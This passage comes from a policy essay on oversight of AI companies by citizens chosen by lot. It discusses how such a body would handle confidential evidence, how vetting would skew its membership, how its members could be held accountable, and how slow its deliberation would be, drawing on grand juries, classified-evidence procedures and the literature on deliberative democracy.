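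### Secret evidence before randomly chosen jurors

American courts have trusted randomly chosen citizens with secrets for more than two centuries. A federal grand jury decides whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime. It has 16 to 23 members and can sit for 18 months, about the term of a member of Ostbelgien's council under the founding rules, or longer. Federal grand juries work almost entirely in secret, unlike California's civil grand juries, which publish their reports.

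Grand jurors do not need a security clearance. Rule 6 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure forbids jurors, prosecutors and court reporters to disclose what happens in grand jury proceedings, and a judge can punish a deliberate violation as contempt of court. Witnesses may still talk about their own testimony. When something leaks, it is often hard to tell whether a juror was responsible, because lawyers, investigators and witnesses know much of the same evidence.

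Grand juries are good evidence that ordinary people can keep secrets, at least secrets like a company's finances or plans. They are less reassuring about dangerous technical details. A grand jury leak might ruin a suspect's reputation or help someone flee, but a leaked method for making a weapon could kill members of the public.

Grand jurors can see confidential evidence, but they depend on the prosecutor, who chooses most of the witnesses and documents. They can ask for more, but they first have to know that something is missing. In *United States v. Williams* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a judge cannot dismiss an otherwise valid indictment just because the prosecutor withheld evidence favouring the suspect from the grand jury. If an AI company chose what a citizen body saw in the same way, members could read hundreds of confidential pages without learning about a test that went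 badly.

Trial jurors sometimes see classified material as well. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 because defendants in spying cases could threaten to reveal secrets in open court unless the government dropped the charges. Under the Act, a judge reads the classified documents privately and decides which matter to the case. The government can then ask to replace a document with a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts. The judge may accept the replacement only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence.

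Jurors in US federal criminal trials do not have to pass a background check, even when they see classified evidence. The security procedures that the Chief Justice issued under the Classified Information Procedures Act exempt them, although the judge may warn them after the verdict not to reveal what they have read.

Two features of this arrangement would suit an AI oversight body. Someone other than the owner of the secret compares the summary with the original, and defence lawyers with security clearance can often argue that the summary leaves out something important. An AI oversight body could appoint a cleared advocate to do the same, and a judge could settle disputes.

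The Act also discourages excessive secrecy. If the judge rules that the defence needs secret information and the government still refuses to release it, the judge can dismiss the charge. A citizen body could apply a similar rule to companies, letting them keep evidence secret but treating any safety claim that relied on it as unproven.

A trial is much easier to manage than permanent oversight, though. The charge limits which documents matter, and the jurors serve for only a few weeks. Members of a standing body would deal with new models and new secrets throughout their terms.

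### Norway's cleared outsiders

The members of Norway's EOS Committee are outsiders with nearly complete access to the intelligence, surveillance and security services they oversee. Parliament elects the seven members, who cannot be sitting legislators. Some are former politicians and others come from fields such as law. They hold the highest security clearance and can inspect the services' premises and search their records. A permanent secretariat with legal and technical staff supports them.

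The committee investigates complaints, criticises unlawful conduct and sends parliament a public report, but it cannot give the services orders. Even its cleared members normally cannot see a small class of especially sensitive material held by the foreign intelligence service, such as the identities of human sources.

This is strong evidence that an overseer does not have to come from the profession it oversees. It is weaker evidence that overseers could be chosen by lottery. Parliament can choose seven people who have held responsible posts, are willing to undergo checks and are likely to pass them. Members can also serve for several years and stand for re-election, so they have time to learn where to look. A body that wanted 100 randomly chosen citizens with the same clearance might have to vet a few hundred volunteers, and it could not select the ones most likely to pass.

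### How vetting changes who serves

Few people accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, even when it involves no vetting. *Expert hearings in mini-publics* describes how researchers in Finland recruited citizens for a 2021 discussion of pandemic restrictions. They sent postcards to 6,000 randomly chosen residents and offered €75 for taking part. Only 261 people, or 4.4%, filled in the recruitment survey. Of these, 163 volunteered, 80 confirmed and 74 turned up. At that rate, a body of 100 would need to send about 8,100 invitations, before any losses to vetting.

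Quotas can correct some of the resulting imbalance. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) notes that university graduates, for instance, tend to be over-represented among volunteers. Organisers therefore limit graduates' share of the seats.

Vetting probably removes people according to their attitudes, which organisers usually do not measure. Suppose, for example, that half the population broadly trusts the authorities and half does not, and that both halves have the same mix of age, sex, region and education. Organisers invite 20,000 people, and trusting people are more likely to volunteer, to accept a background check and to pass it. The percentages are assumptions, although the average volunteering rate, 2.5%, is close to Finland's.

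| Stage | Trusting people | Distrustful people | Trusting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Volunteer (3% and 2%) | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Accept a background check (80% and 50%) | 240 | 100 | 71% |
| Pass the check (90% and 80%) | 216 | 80 | 73% |

Now suppose that graduates make up 35% of the population but 60% of the people who passed. A quota of 35 graduates on a panel of 100 corrects that exactly. But trusting people make up 73% of both the graduates and the non-graduates who passed, so the panel will have about 73 trusting members whatever the education quota. Quotas for age, sex and region fail for the same reason, so the panel would match the census on every published characteristic and still have far too many trusting members.

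This could easily change a decision. Suppose 80% of distrustful people and 40% of trusting people support a proposal to make companies publish more of their test results. Support would be 60% in the whole population but 51% on the vetted panel, which is nearly a tie.

Random selection can also produce an unrepresentative panel. With 100 members, chance could shift the result by about ten percentage points in either direction. However, this error varies in direction between panels and shrinks as panels get larger, whereas vetting would tilt every panel the same way, whatever its size.

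Better selection methods cannot remove the tilt either. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm makes the chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow, but only among people already in the pool. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) also estimates how likely each person was to volunteer and gives more weight to those who were less likely. Someone with a 2% chance of volunteering should be twice as likely to be picked from the pool as someone with a 4% chance. But organisers have to estimate those chances from what they know about people, so two women of the same age and education would get the same estimate even if one of them distrusted the authorities. The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of volunteering, which is not true of people who would never let the state examine their bank accounts.

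Attitudes are correlated with demographic characteristics, so quotas would correct part of the imbalance. But vetting would also make some demographic imbalances worse. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies to show that young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people in less permanent housing are disproportionately likely to drop out. A background check would give them another reason to leave, and it may be especially difficult for someone who has moved often and cannot document every address. If a quota called for 20 early school-leavers and only 22 had passed the checks, the lottery would exclude only two of them, so their selection would hardly be random.

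Even without vetting, organisers have struggled to include enough working-class people. *Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* finds that women and young people had roughly their fair share of seats in the French climate convention and two German assemblies, but working-class people had only about half of theirs.

Some evidence suggests that the first stage of the example is backwards. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* cites an analysis of Irish assemblies in which supporters and participants tended to be either dissatisfied with government policy or unusually engaged in politics. Distrustful people might then be more likely to volunteer, and vetting would partly offset the imbalance by driving them away. But most assemblies do not collect information about members' attitudes at the start, so organisers would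 not know whether the two effects had cancelled out.

An AI body could ask volunteers how much they trust AI companies and government and set a quota based on the answers, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change. This would be the most useful single correction, but it requires a good survey of the whole population for comparison and honest answers from volunteers. It also cannot replace the people who left with others just like them. A distrustful person who agrees to a background check may be less distrustful than one who refuses.

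In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) argue that organisers should stop justifying assemblies by their resemblance to the public. Most assemblies are too small to resemble it, with a median of 40 members in an OECD database, and quotas do not solve the problem. They suggest other justifications, such as preventing organised minorities from dominating a decision. On that view, a vetted panel could usefully check whether a company had hidden a failed test, because the answer does not depend on whose values the panel shares. The argument is weaker when members decide how much risk society should accept. Spada and Peixoto also cite experimental evidence that even a slight loss of representativeness noticeably reduces an assembly's legitimacy with the public.

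### Giving different members different access

The obvious solution to the dilemma is tiered access, in which people see different levels of detail depending on their task and vetting. Every member could see test results, the list of incidents and the reasons for delays. A smaller group could read internal reports and trade secrets that affect safety. Only technical specialists would see dangerous instructions and unfixed security weaknesses, and they would tell members how serious each one was. Unvetted members would then know few secrets that could do lasting harm.

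Members in the lowest tier could not check whether the company had put a document in the right tier, and a company has an incentive to label an embarrassing result as dangerous. An independent official should therefore make the final decision about each disputed document, and should publish how often companies had asked for more secrecy than a document needed. The labels should also expire, because a security weakness that the company fixed a year ago no longer needs the same protection.

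The smaller group could be a cleared subpanel of perhaps seven to ten members. Organisers should choose the full body first, without vetting, and then ask for volunteers from it. The full body would then remain a cross-section, and the problem in the example above would affect only the subpanel, where it would be easier to correct. If the body had 60 trusting and 40 distrustful members, the same rates of acceptance and clearance would leave about 43 trusting and 16 distrustful candidates. A confidential survey of members' attitudes could identify the two groups, and a lottery could then pick five candidates from each.

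The agency that carries out the checks should not be one that the body oversees or that promotes the AI industry, because such an agency could quietly exclude members it finds inconvenient. Anyone rejected should have a right of appeal.

The other members could not verify what the subpanel told them. If it reported that a model was safe but could not explain why without revealing a secret, they would have to trust its seven members. That is better than trusting one company, but a lobbyist could befriend seven people more easily than 100. The subpanel should report its votes and any dissent, so that the others at least know when its members disagree, and its membership should change more often than that of the full body.

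All members could read summaries certified by an independent auditor without undergoing checks. Illinois already has part of this system, but its audits cover whether a company has followed the law and its own published safety framework. An auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed a weak framework. A citizen body's auditor should instead answer questions written by members and certify that a summary omits nothing that would change a reasonable reader's view. Members still could not check the auditor's judgement about what was important. The auditor should work for the body and be paid from the levy, not by the company.

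Members could read original documents in a secure reading room but not take copies away. This works well against accidental leaks and bulk theft, but does not stop members from describing what they read. The restrictions that Illinois allows for auditors would be much harder on lay people. A professional can remember a technical report's weak points after one reading, but a lay member who cannot take notes might not notice that this year's report contradicts last year's, and could not show a puzzling passage to an outside expert. The body should run the room itself, keep members' notes in a locked cabinet there and let members bring a cleared adviser. New members could then read their predecessors' notes.

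Penalties for leaking can support any of these arrangements. Grand jurors who leak can be punished for contempt, and members of an AI body could face fines or prosecution for deliberate disclosure. Members with access to price-sensitive information should also have to give up trading AI companies' shares, a rule that matters more now that Anthropic is publicly listed. Penalties cannot reverse a leak, and they work poorly when many people know the same secret. They also discourage members from consulting outsiders, which makes it harder for members to check what insiders tell them. A member who finds evidence of a crime should be allowed to take it to a prosecutor without being punished.

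The body needs a court-enforced power to compel disclosure, because none of these measures can make a company hand over a document it refuses to provide. Existing fines may be too small to have the same effect. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and its rules for large developers apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A fine for one violation would therefore always be less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. Companies would probably worry more about a rule that let the body treat withheld evidence as unfavourable to them.

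Even with a power to compel, members can demand only documents they know about. A company should therefore have to give the body a signed inventory of every safety test on its frontier models, including abandoned tests and tests of models it never released. Members could pick entries at random and ask the auditor to inspect the full records. However, a company that must list every test may run fewer of them or stop writing down the results. The body could reduce that temptation by requiring certain tests and treating a missing record as a failure.

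Employees are the best check on whether the inventory is complete. California protects safety staff who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person within their own company about a serious danger, but a citizen body is not on that list. An older state law protects people who give evidence of lawbreaking to a public body holding an inquiry. It might cover some cases, but it might not help an employee whose company had hidden a frightening test result without breaking any law. Legislators who create a citizen body should add it to the list and give it at least one cleared person whom a worried employee could call.

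## Accountability compared with elected bodies

Even if the members of a citizen body get all the evidence they ask for and weigh it carefully, they can still make a serious mistake about an AI model. Voters could remove legislators who made the same mistake, but they cannot remove members who were chosen by lottery and whose terms will soon end anyway. Critics conclude that such people should not hold power over others, however well they mean.

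The argument has three premises: people who hold public power should answer to those it affects, elections make politicians answerable, and nothing else could make a citizen body answerable. Hardly anyone rejects the first premise. The dispute is about how well elections hold politicians accountable and whether anything else could do the same for a citizen body.

### What accountability requires

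Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but their reports can lead a parliament to pressure a minister. For some officials, having to explain themselves on television is a penalty.

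Under this definition, the transparency and public consultation that advocates of citizen bodies offer are not enough to make a body accountable. Transparency does not require anyone in particular to examine what the body publishes. Consultation happens before a decision, while accountability concerns what someone has already done.

Critics of lotteries usually raise accountability together with authorisation, meaning how someone came to hold power, but the two are separate issues. The table compares an elected legislator with a member of a citizen body that has no special safeguards.

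| | Elected legislator | Member chosen by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Voters choose the person, usually along with a party programme | A law creates the body, but nobody chooses the person |
| Explanation | Has to defend a record when seeking re-election | None, unless the law requires it |
| Questioning | By opponents and journalists | By other members, during deliberation |
| Judgement | By voters, every few years | By public opinion, without a formal vote |
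| Consequences | May lose the seat | Prosecution for a crime such as bribery, but nothing for a bad decision |

Most regulators are unelected, as are citizens chosen by lot, but regulators belong to a chain of delegation that Bovens describes. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to officials, and each has to answer to the one before. Citizens chosen by lot are outside this chain because no politician appointed them.

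The body itself can still have democratic authority. A legislature that creates it by statute can change or abolish it, and voters can sometimes approve it directly. In an interview with Chwalisz, in *Politics Without Politicians*, Hélène Landemore gives Michigan's redistricting commission as her favourite example. It consists of four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents, all ordinary voters. Michigan's voters authorised the commission through a constitutional change brought about by a social movement, but they did not choose its members. In 2021 it drew binding electoral maps.

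That answers the complaint that nobody gave such a body its power, but it does not help anyone who thinks the members have used that power badly.

### Lafont's objection to blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in her 2020 book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, argues that a citizen body with the power to decide would be undemocratic even if it decided well. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

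1. People govern themselves only if they can help shape the laws they live under and can see reasons for those laws that they could accept.
2. When a small assembly decides, everyone outside it has no say in the result.
3. It does not help that the members resemble the public, because they change their minds as they learn, and people who have not been through the same process may disagree with them.
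4. Everyone else therefore has to defer blindly to the assembly, which is incompatible with self-government.

In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, a reply to her critics, Lafont says that theories which expect this kind of deference are not theories of democracy. She also predicts that if laws stop depending on public opinion, the two will diverge, and people will feel less attached to the laws and may enforce them less reliably. Talbott, in *How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become Before…*, calls this the concern about alienation.

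The third premise is the most original, and it fits AI well. Suppose 60% of members oppose the release of a new model when they first meet, and 70% support it after three months of briefings. Outsiders who still oppose the release will see a group that is supposed to resemble them doing the opposite of what they want. Better deliberation could widen the gap between members and the public, since members are supposed to learn things the public does not know.

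The first premise sets a high standard. No law in a large country has everyone's agreement, and few voters could explain the AI laws that their own parliament has passed. They defer to legislators, as they do to judges and safety inspectors. But they can vote legislators out at the next election, and Lafont objects that a citizen body gives them no such opportunity.

Most replies therefore focus on the second premise. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) argues that the public need not defer blindly if an elected chamber must consider whatever the citizen chamber passes, because people can then examine each proposal and press their representatives to stop it. Talbott likewise thinks that gradually moving to a mix of elected and randomly selected bodies would largely remove both of Lafont's concerns. A purely advisory body would not require the public to defer.

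*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational kinds of blind deference. A safeguard could remove one of these and leave another. If a citizen body published all its evidence, for instance, the public would be much better informed but would have no more power to change the decision.

*The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a commentary on the book, finds Lafont's arguments against rule by lottery good but insufficient to show that such rule would be wrong. That seems right for AI oversight. The arguments show that the public needs some way to reverse a citizen body's decisions, but it does not have to do so by electing the body's members.

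### The incentive to do the job well

The political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick are more concerned with how members would behave. They argue in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2020) that elections let voters choose better representatives and give those representatives a reason to please voters once in office, while a lottery does neither.

Landa and Pevnick base their argument on what they call pivotality, or how much difference one person's decision makes to the outcome. An ordinary voter makes almost no difference and so has little reason to study the issues. A legislator makes much more difference and also wants to keep the seat, which is a reason to use that influence carefully. A member chosen by lot has a legislator's influence but no seat to keep. Landa and Pevnick consider this combination dangerous, and cite experimental evidence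 that people decide more selfishly when they have more influence and do not have to answer for it.

An AI company known for giving well-paid jobs to former members who supported it could influence current members without offering anyone a bribe. A legislator who helped the company too openly might lose the next election, but a member chosen by lot will leave office on the same day regardless. Members could also vote themselves generous pay and pensions. Even if they resemble the public, holding office gives them an interest that the rest of the public does not share.

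Landa and Pevnick consider two other protections. They think it unwise to rely on civic duty when members could gain so much by ignoring it. Penalties might work, but would deter cautious people from serving, and replacements of the same age and sex might be bolder or fonder of fame. Landa and Pevnick admit that only experiments could show how large this effect is. Compulsory service would prevent it, but they consider that too great a loss of freedom.

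That last judgement is too hasty for short service, since many countries already require people to sit on trial juries. It is more persuasive for a standing body whose members serve two or three years.

No country is governed by lottery, so nobody has been able to test this argument on one. Existing assemblies have not produced obvious scandals, but Landa and Pevnick point out that most of them only give advice, and that British Columbia's assembly on voting systems dealt with a subject that had no obvious winners and losers in advance. Decisions about whether to block an AI model would have many obvious winners and losers.

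Some evidence suggests that people do less when they have no future in a job. Cain and Kousser suspected that Californian legislators nearing their term limits put less effort into unglamorous work. But those legislators were career politicians whose careers were being cut short, and citizens who never expected a political career may react differently. Pénigaud de Mourgues observed in *The Oasis and the Mirage* that members of the French climate convention mostly wanted to do a good job. He also thinks that nobody can yet say whether citizens with real power would be easier or harder to corrupt than politicians.

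Reducing a body's power gives people less reason to corrupt it, but Landa and Pevnick point out that it also makes the body less useful. A panel that can only accept or reject a proposal is weaker than it looks, because whoever drafts the proposal can offer the smallest improvement that members will accept. An AI company could do this with its safety plans.

Some critics would prefer citizen bodies to inform voters and politicians, and everyone to treat their conclusions as useful but fallible evidence. Once people treat such a body as an authority, it becomes worth corrupting even if it has no legal power. This is a serious problem for the trusted witness that Landemore and Tang propose.

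### How well elections punish mistakes about AI

Guerrero, who would replace elected legislatures with ones chosen by lottery, replies that elections provide much less accountability than they seem to. He calls the kind worth having "meaningful accountability", in which voters know enough to judge what their representatives have done. *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (Guerrero 2021) lists four kinds of ignorance that can prevent it, restating an argument from his 2014 essay "Against Elections".

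Suppose a legislator votes to drop a rule requiring outside tests of AI models. Voters may not know about the vote, may not understand what outside tests do, or may be unable to tell whether dropping the rule is good for the country or for them personally. In any of these cases, the legislator has little reason to fear them. Guerrero expects powerful interests, which do watch politicians, to take advantage, because a politician can safely do them favours when voters are not watching.

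Landa and Pevnick reply that voters do not need to understand policies if they can judge results. Someone can tell that the economy is doing badly without knowing which law caused it. They suggest that voters who ignore policy debates may get better policies, because politicians who expect voters to judge them on results have less reason to adopt popular but foolish ideas.

Voting on results works poorly when the harm is rare. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 2% a year under weak rules and 1% under strict rules. Legislators who chose weak rules would have a 92% chance of finishing a four-year term without an accident, compared with 96% for those who chose strict rules. Strict rules would halve the yearly risk, but in most terms voters would see no accident either way. If strict rules also slowed the economy, voters might punish the more careful legislators.

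Elections should do better with harms that are common and easy to notice, such as fraud using cloned voices. They may also have some effect on rare harms, since even a small chance of being blamed for a disaster could worry a politician. But the politician might expect to retire before it happens. In the Rutgers interview *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, Guerrero complains that officials care most about what they can claim credit for before the next election.

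Voters can also blame politicians for events that politicians don't control. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in 2016 that voters had punished incumbents for events such as shark attacks. Landa and Pevnick cite several later studies that raise serious doubts about this evidence, so it should carry little weight. But Landa and Pevnick do accept that a single vote every few years is a blunt way to judge someone who has acted on dozens of issues. A voter who dislikes a senator's record on AI may still prefer that senator on taxes and health care.

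Together, these points weaken the objection's second premise but do not defeat it. Elections probably do little to make legislators careful about rare AI disasters, but they let voters remove a government after one without proving that anyone broke a rule.

### An equal chance of serving and an equal say

Guerrero's 2024 book *Lottocracy* proposes replacing elections with twenty of his single-issue legislatures, each with 450 members. Lafont and Nadia Urbinati responded the same year in *The Lottocratic Mentality*, arguing that the proposal rests on a misunderstanding of political equality.

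According to Pénigaud de Mourgues's review, the book distinguishes an equal chance of holding power from an equal share in it. A lottery gives everyone the same tiny chance to impose decisions on everybody else. In an election, all voters exercise power together by choosing between programmes, which limits what their representatives can do until the next vote. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* puts the share of Americans who would have no direct influence over policy at any given time under Guerrero's scheme at about 99.997%.

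Guerrero replies that a person's lifetime chance of serving would be about 12%, which he considers more meaningful than the chance of deciding an election with one vote. But his twenty legislatures would seat only 3,000 new members a year. In a country with about 260 million adults, each person would have about one chance in 1,400 of serving over 60 years of adult life. Nearly all of the 12% would have to come from other bodies chosen by lot. For Frazier's AI Council, which would seat 100 people every two years, the lifetime chance would be about one in 87,000. This defence does not work for a single AI body, because almost nobody would ever serve on it.

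Lafont and Urbinati also object to the idea that an assembly can stand in for the public because it resembles the public. They compare this to populist leaders' claim to embody the people, and argue that both claims remove the need to justify decisions to anyone who disagrees. Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks the comparison is unfair to advocates of lotteries. He points out that nobody would tell a stranger, "You must obey me, because I am like you", so an unelected assembly would have to work hard to win consent.

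His observations of two French conventions nevertheless give the critics some support. In a questionnaire, most members of the climate convention said they represented themselves or people like them. They ended up distrusting the general public even more than they distrusted the government. Members who think this way may be honest and hard-working, but are unlikely to feel they owe outsiders an explanation.

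Guerrero answers the accountability objection differently. According to *Lottocracy*, Greene's (2026) review of his book, he separates moral accountability from political accountability. He thinks moral accountability is the valuable kind and that people chosen by lot can have as much of it as politicians. Greene objects that the two are hard to separate because political accountability often encourages the moral kind. A legislator who expects to defend a vote in public may think harder about whether it is right.

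Greene also worries that mass movements would have no way to gain power in a country without elections. Angry voters can take over a party or start a new one, but they cannot change the direction of a body whose members are chosen by lottery. Bagg similarly values elections because they let opponents see a clear way to bring about change. This argument is strong against replacing parliament, but weaker against adding a single citizen body to oversee AI. A movement that wanted stricter AI rules could still elect legislators who promised to change that body's powers.

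Lafont and Urbinati also reject most mixed systems, including second chambers chosen by lot. But they would accept a citizen body that helped the whole public to decide. In the version they favour, citizens could propose ballot measures, a randomly selected panel would choose and improve them, and everyone would vote on the result. Pénigaud de Mourgues notes that this would still give the panel considerable power. Such a process could suit a broad question about how much risk from AI a country should accept, but the public could hardly vote on every new model.

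### What the French conventions reveal about public consent

Landemore thinks a citizen body can answer to the public by justifying its proposals openly or putting them to a referendum. She told Chwalisz that members of the French climate convention refused a referendum because they feared the public would reject their work, and she thinks social media misled them. Polls found majority support for 13 of the convention's 14 main proposals. The exception was a lower speed limit on motorways, which was also the least popular proposal inside the convention.

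Chwalisz thought the members might have had a point, because they had spent months on the subject, while a referendum would have asked everyone else for a quick opinion. She added that, according to polling, the public wanted the convention's recommendations to be binding. Landemore is a founding adviser to Chwalisz's organisation, so neither is neutral, but these results are still encouraging.

Surveys that find public support for citizen bodies do not show that people would accept a decision they disliked. If 60% of the public supports a proposal, those people will probably accept it whoever makes the decision. The test of the body's own authority is whether the other 40% accept it too. A better survey would present people with an AI decision that went against their wishes, vary whether a parliament, a regulator or a citizen body had made it, and compare how many accepted it. It should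 state that the decision was binding, because it is easier to like a panel that only gives advice.

Elected politicians may be harder to persuade than the public. At the later French convention on the end of life, a member asked why it had less power than the climate convention. According to Landemore, the president of the National Assembly lost her temper and told members they had no legitimacy to decide.

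It is also unfair to hold members responsible for decisions they did not control. A former member of the end-of-life convention recalled that organisers had kept so much control over the agenda and the experts that members never learned to govern themselves. Given the choice, they let the facilitators write the report because they did not trust one another to do it. To avoid this, the 17-member governance committee of an assembly in Connecticut planned to give up its votes on 11 July 2026 and let the citizens make the remaining decisions, including which experts to hear, within some fixed rules.

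### Who answers when a panel clears a dangerous model

Suppose a citizen body has 99 members with three-year terms, and a third of them leave every January. In June, it votes 60 to 39 to let a company release a new model. Twenty-one months later, criminals use the model to shut down several hospitals' computers, and patients die.

Two groups of members have left by then. If supporters and opponents of the release left at the same rate, 20 of the 60 supporters and 13 of the 39 opponents remain. The other 66 members joined after the vote. Dissolving the body would therefore punish 79 people who did not vote for the release, while the 40 supporters who had already left would go unpunished.

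Bovens describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. He writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions" in organisations whose members leave before their ideas take effect. Elected legislators leave too, but their parties usually remain, and voters can punish a party for what its former members did. A citizen body has no parties, so blame must fall on an individual or the institution.

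Bovens describes four ways to deal with the problem. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or the person at the top, or every member equally, or each person according to what they did. He considers the last the fairest, but it requires an investigation into what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The company hid a failed safety test | The company and the managers involved | Fines, damages or prosecution |
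| Staff knew about the failed test but left it out of the briefing | The head of the secretariat and whoever wrote the briefing | Dismissal |
| An auditor certified an incomplete summary | The auditor | Loss of the contract, or professional discipline |
| A member voted for release in return for a job | The member and the company | Prosecution |
| The law allowed too much risk | The legislators who wrote it | Defeat at the next election |
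| Members had good evidence, followed the law and were unlucky | The body, which has to explain its decision | A change in its rules or powers |

In most of these cases, someone other than an ordinary member is mainly at fault. Pénigaud de Mourgues observed that facilitators in the French conventions were the real "masterminds" of the discussions and faced few checks. An inquiry that questioned only the members would miss some of the people with the most influence.

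The law creating the body should also state that a company remains legally responsible for harm even with the body's approval, particularly if the company withheld evidence. Otherwise the company could use a favourable vote as a defence in court, and the patients' families might have nobody to sue.

The last row is the hardest for defenders of a citizen body to answer. Voters can vote out a government that was merely unlucky, or that made a reasonable choice that voters now regret. This may be unfair to the politicians, but it allows the public to change course without finding anyone guilty. To do the same with a citizen body, the public needs some power over its decisions or over the body itself.

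### Reasons, recall, courts and override

The simplest safeguard is to make the body publish its reasons for each decision, along with those of members who disagreed. Pénigaud de Mourgues found that members of the French conventions often struggled to say why they had changed their minds, and soon forgot their reasons or risked inventing them afterwards. Members should therefore write a short explanation when they vote. Staff could edit the final report but should not supply the reasons, because the public would then be judging the staff's reasoning instead of the members'.

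Published reasons create accountability only if someone can question them. A parliamentary committee could hold a public hearing after each major decision and call several members chosen by lot, together with the head of the secretariat. Former members could have a duty to attend, if asked, for two years after leaving. Some evidence would be confidential, so part of the hearing might have to be private. The committee could not punish anyone for an honest vote, but members would have a reason to prepare if they knew it might question them.

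Ostbelgien's parliament has to explain any refusal to act on a recommendation from a citizens' assembly. That duty makes the government answer to the assembly's members, but it doesn't make the members answer to the public. It still helps, because when a minister publicly accepts advice on AI, voters can blame that minister for the result.

Measured rates of government response depend heavily on what counts as a response. Chwalisz cites a study by KNOCA, a climate assembly research network, that followed the French recommendations for several years and found that the vast majority reached legislation "in some form". Doyle and Walsh found a far lower rate for constitutional change in Ireland, but amending a constitution is harder than passing a law, and "in some form" can include a much weaker version of a recommendation. A government answering an AI body should have to say whether it has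 adopted each recommendation in full, changed it or refused it, and its actions should be checked against that answer in a later report.

Recall, meaning removal before the end of a term, should be available for misconduct but not for unpopular votes. The grounds could include taking undisclosed money, leaking secrets and repeatedly missing meetings. If members could be removed for their opinions, a government or a well-funded campaign could get rid of the most critical members. The threat of such removal would also discourage cautious people from serving, as Landa and Pevnick predict for any severe penalty.

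A separate panel chosen by lot could decide these cases. Bagg mentions an Athenian precedent, in which randomly selected citizens audited certain officials as they left power. An AI oversight body could do the same, with a new panel reviewing each departing group's payments, outside contacts and attendance. An audit on departure suits short terms better than recall does, because some misconduct will come to light only as members leave. A follow-up check a few years later could establish whether any former members had gone to work for an AI company.

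Courts can enforce rules about how the body decides. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges apply detailed standards that already exist. A judge could overturn a decision if members had exceeded their powers, ignored evidence that the law required them to consider or failed to give reasons. Judges should not ask whether the decision was wise, because that would replace the members' judgement with their own. But if the law says only that a model must be "safe", it will be hard to judge whether a decision was lawful without also judging whether it was wise.

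Court review could also favour the companies. A company that loses a decision knows what it has lost and can afford to sue, while the people a dangerous model might harm do not yet know who they are, and a court may refuse to hear them. Members would then learn that a refusal leads to a lawsuit and an approval usually does not. To balance this, the law could allow consumer groups, public officials or a minority of the body's members to challenge an approval.

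Legislative override is the closest substitute for an election. If parliament can reverse any decision of the citizen body, the public no longer has to defer blindly, because voters can punish legislators for using the power or for failing to use it. This answers most of Lafont's objection. But override also lets AI companies go back to lobbying politicians, whose need for campaign money was one reason for creating a citizen body.

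If the citizen body's decisions take effect only after parliament approves them, the body is in effect an adviser. If they stand unless parliament reverses them, legislators can avoid a difficult issue by never holding a vote, then blame the citizens. A better rule would let decisions stand by default but require a recorded vote whenever a fifth of legislators, or enough petition signatories, asked for one. Parliament would also have to publish its reasons for any override, so that legislators who voted to reverse a safety decision had to defend that choice under their own names.

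## Slow deliberation and fast AI progress

Critics think a citizen body would be too slow even without hearings, court review and parliamentary override, which would make it more accountable but delay its decisions further. Ordinary people need months to learn about a subject and agree on an answer, while AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a developer may have replaced a model by the time members reach a view on it.

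This objection assumes that overseeing AI means judging models one at a time. A body that mostly set rules in advance could work much more slowly and still be useful.

### Where the time goes

Decision time runs from when a question arises until the body's answer takes effect. In that time, organisers have to recruit members and teach them about the subject. The members then deliberate and report, and the government has to respond.

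The best figures come from the OECD, which collected data on 289 deliberative exercises up to 2019. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that inviting people and drawing members from the volunteers took three to eight weeks. About half the organisers needed 12 weeks or more to prepare materials and agendas, though they could do this while recruiting. Citizens' assemblies then met for an average of 18.8 days spread over 47 weeks. Citizens' juries, which are smaller, met for an average of 4.1 days over five weeks. The assembly average is less reliable because it covers only six assemblies, compared with 115 juries. Most exercises of all kinds took six or seven months from the start of recruitment to the last meeting.

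The official response adds to the time deliberation takes. In 2014, a panel of 43 Melbourne residents met six times over four months to advise on the city's ten-year financial plan. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė praise the council's reply, which accepted 10 of the panel's 11 recommendations and explained each decision. The reply took seven months, nearly twice as long as the panel's work.

A standing body has already recruited its members and taught them the basics, but they still need a briefing on each new question and time to discuss it. Some standing bodies also have to recruit new people for each question. Ostbelgien's permanent council convenes a new assembly each time, and its founding rules required that assembly to meet at least three times over three months, according to Česnulaitytė in *Models of representative deliberative processes*.

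Suppose a company has built a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. The government asks citizens whether the company should delay releasing the model until software makers have fixed the flaws it exploits. The table shows the estimated number of weeks an answer would take.

| Stage | One-off assembly | One-off jury | Standing panel, monthly weekends | Standing panel, on call |
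|---|---|---|---|---|
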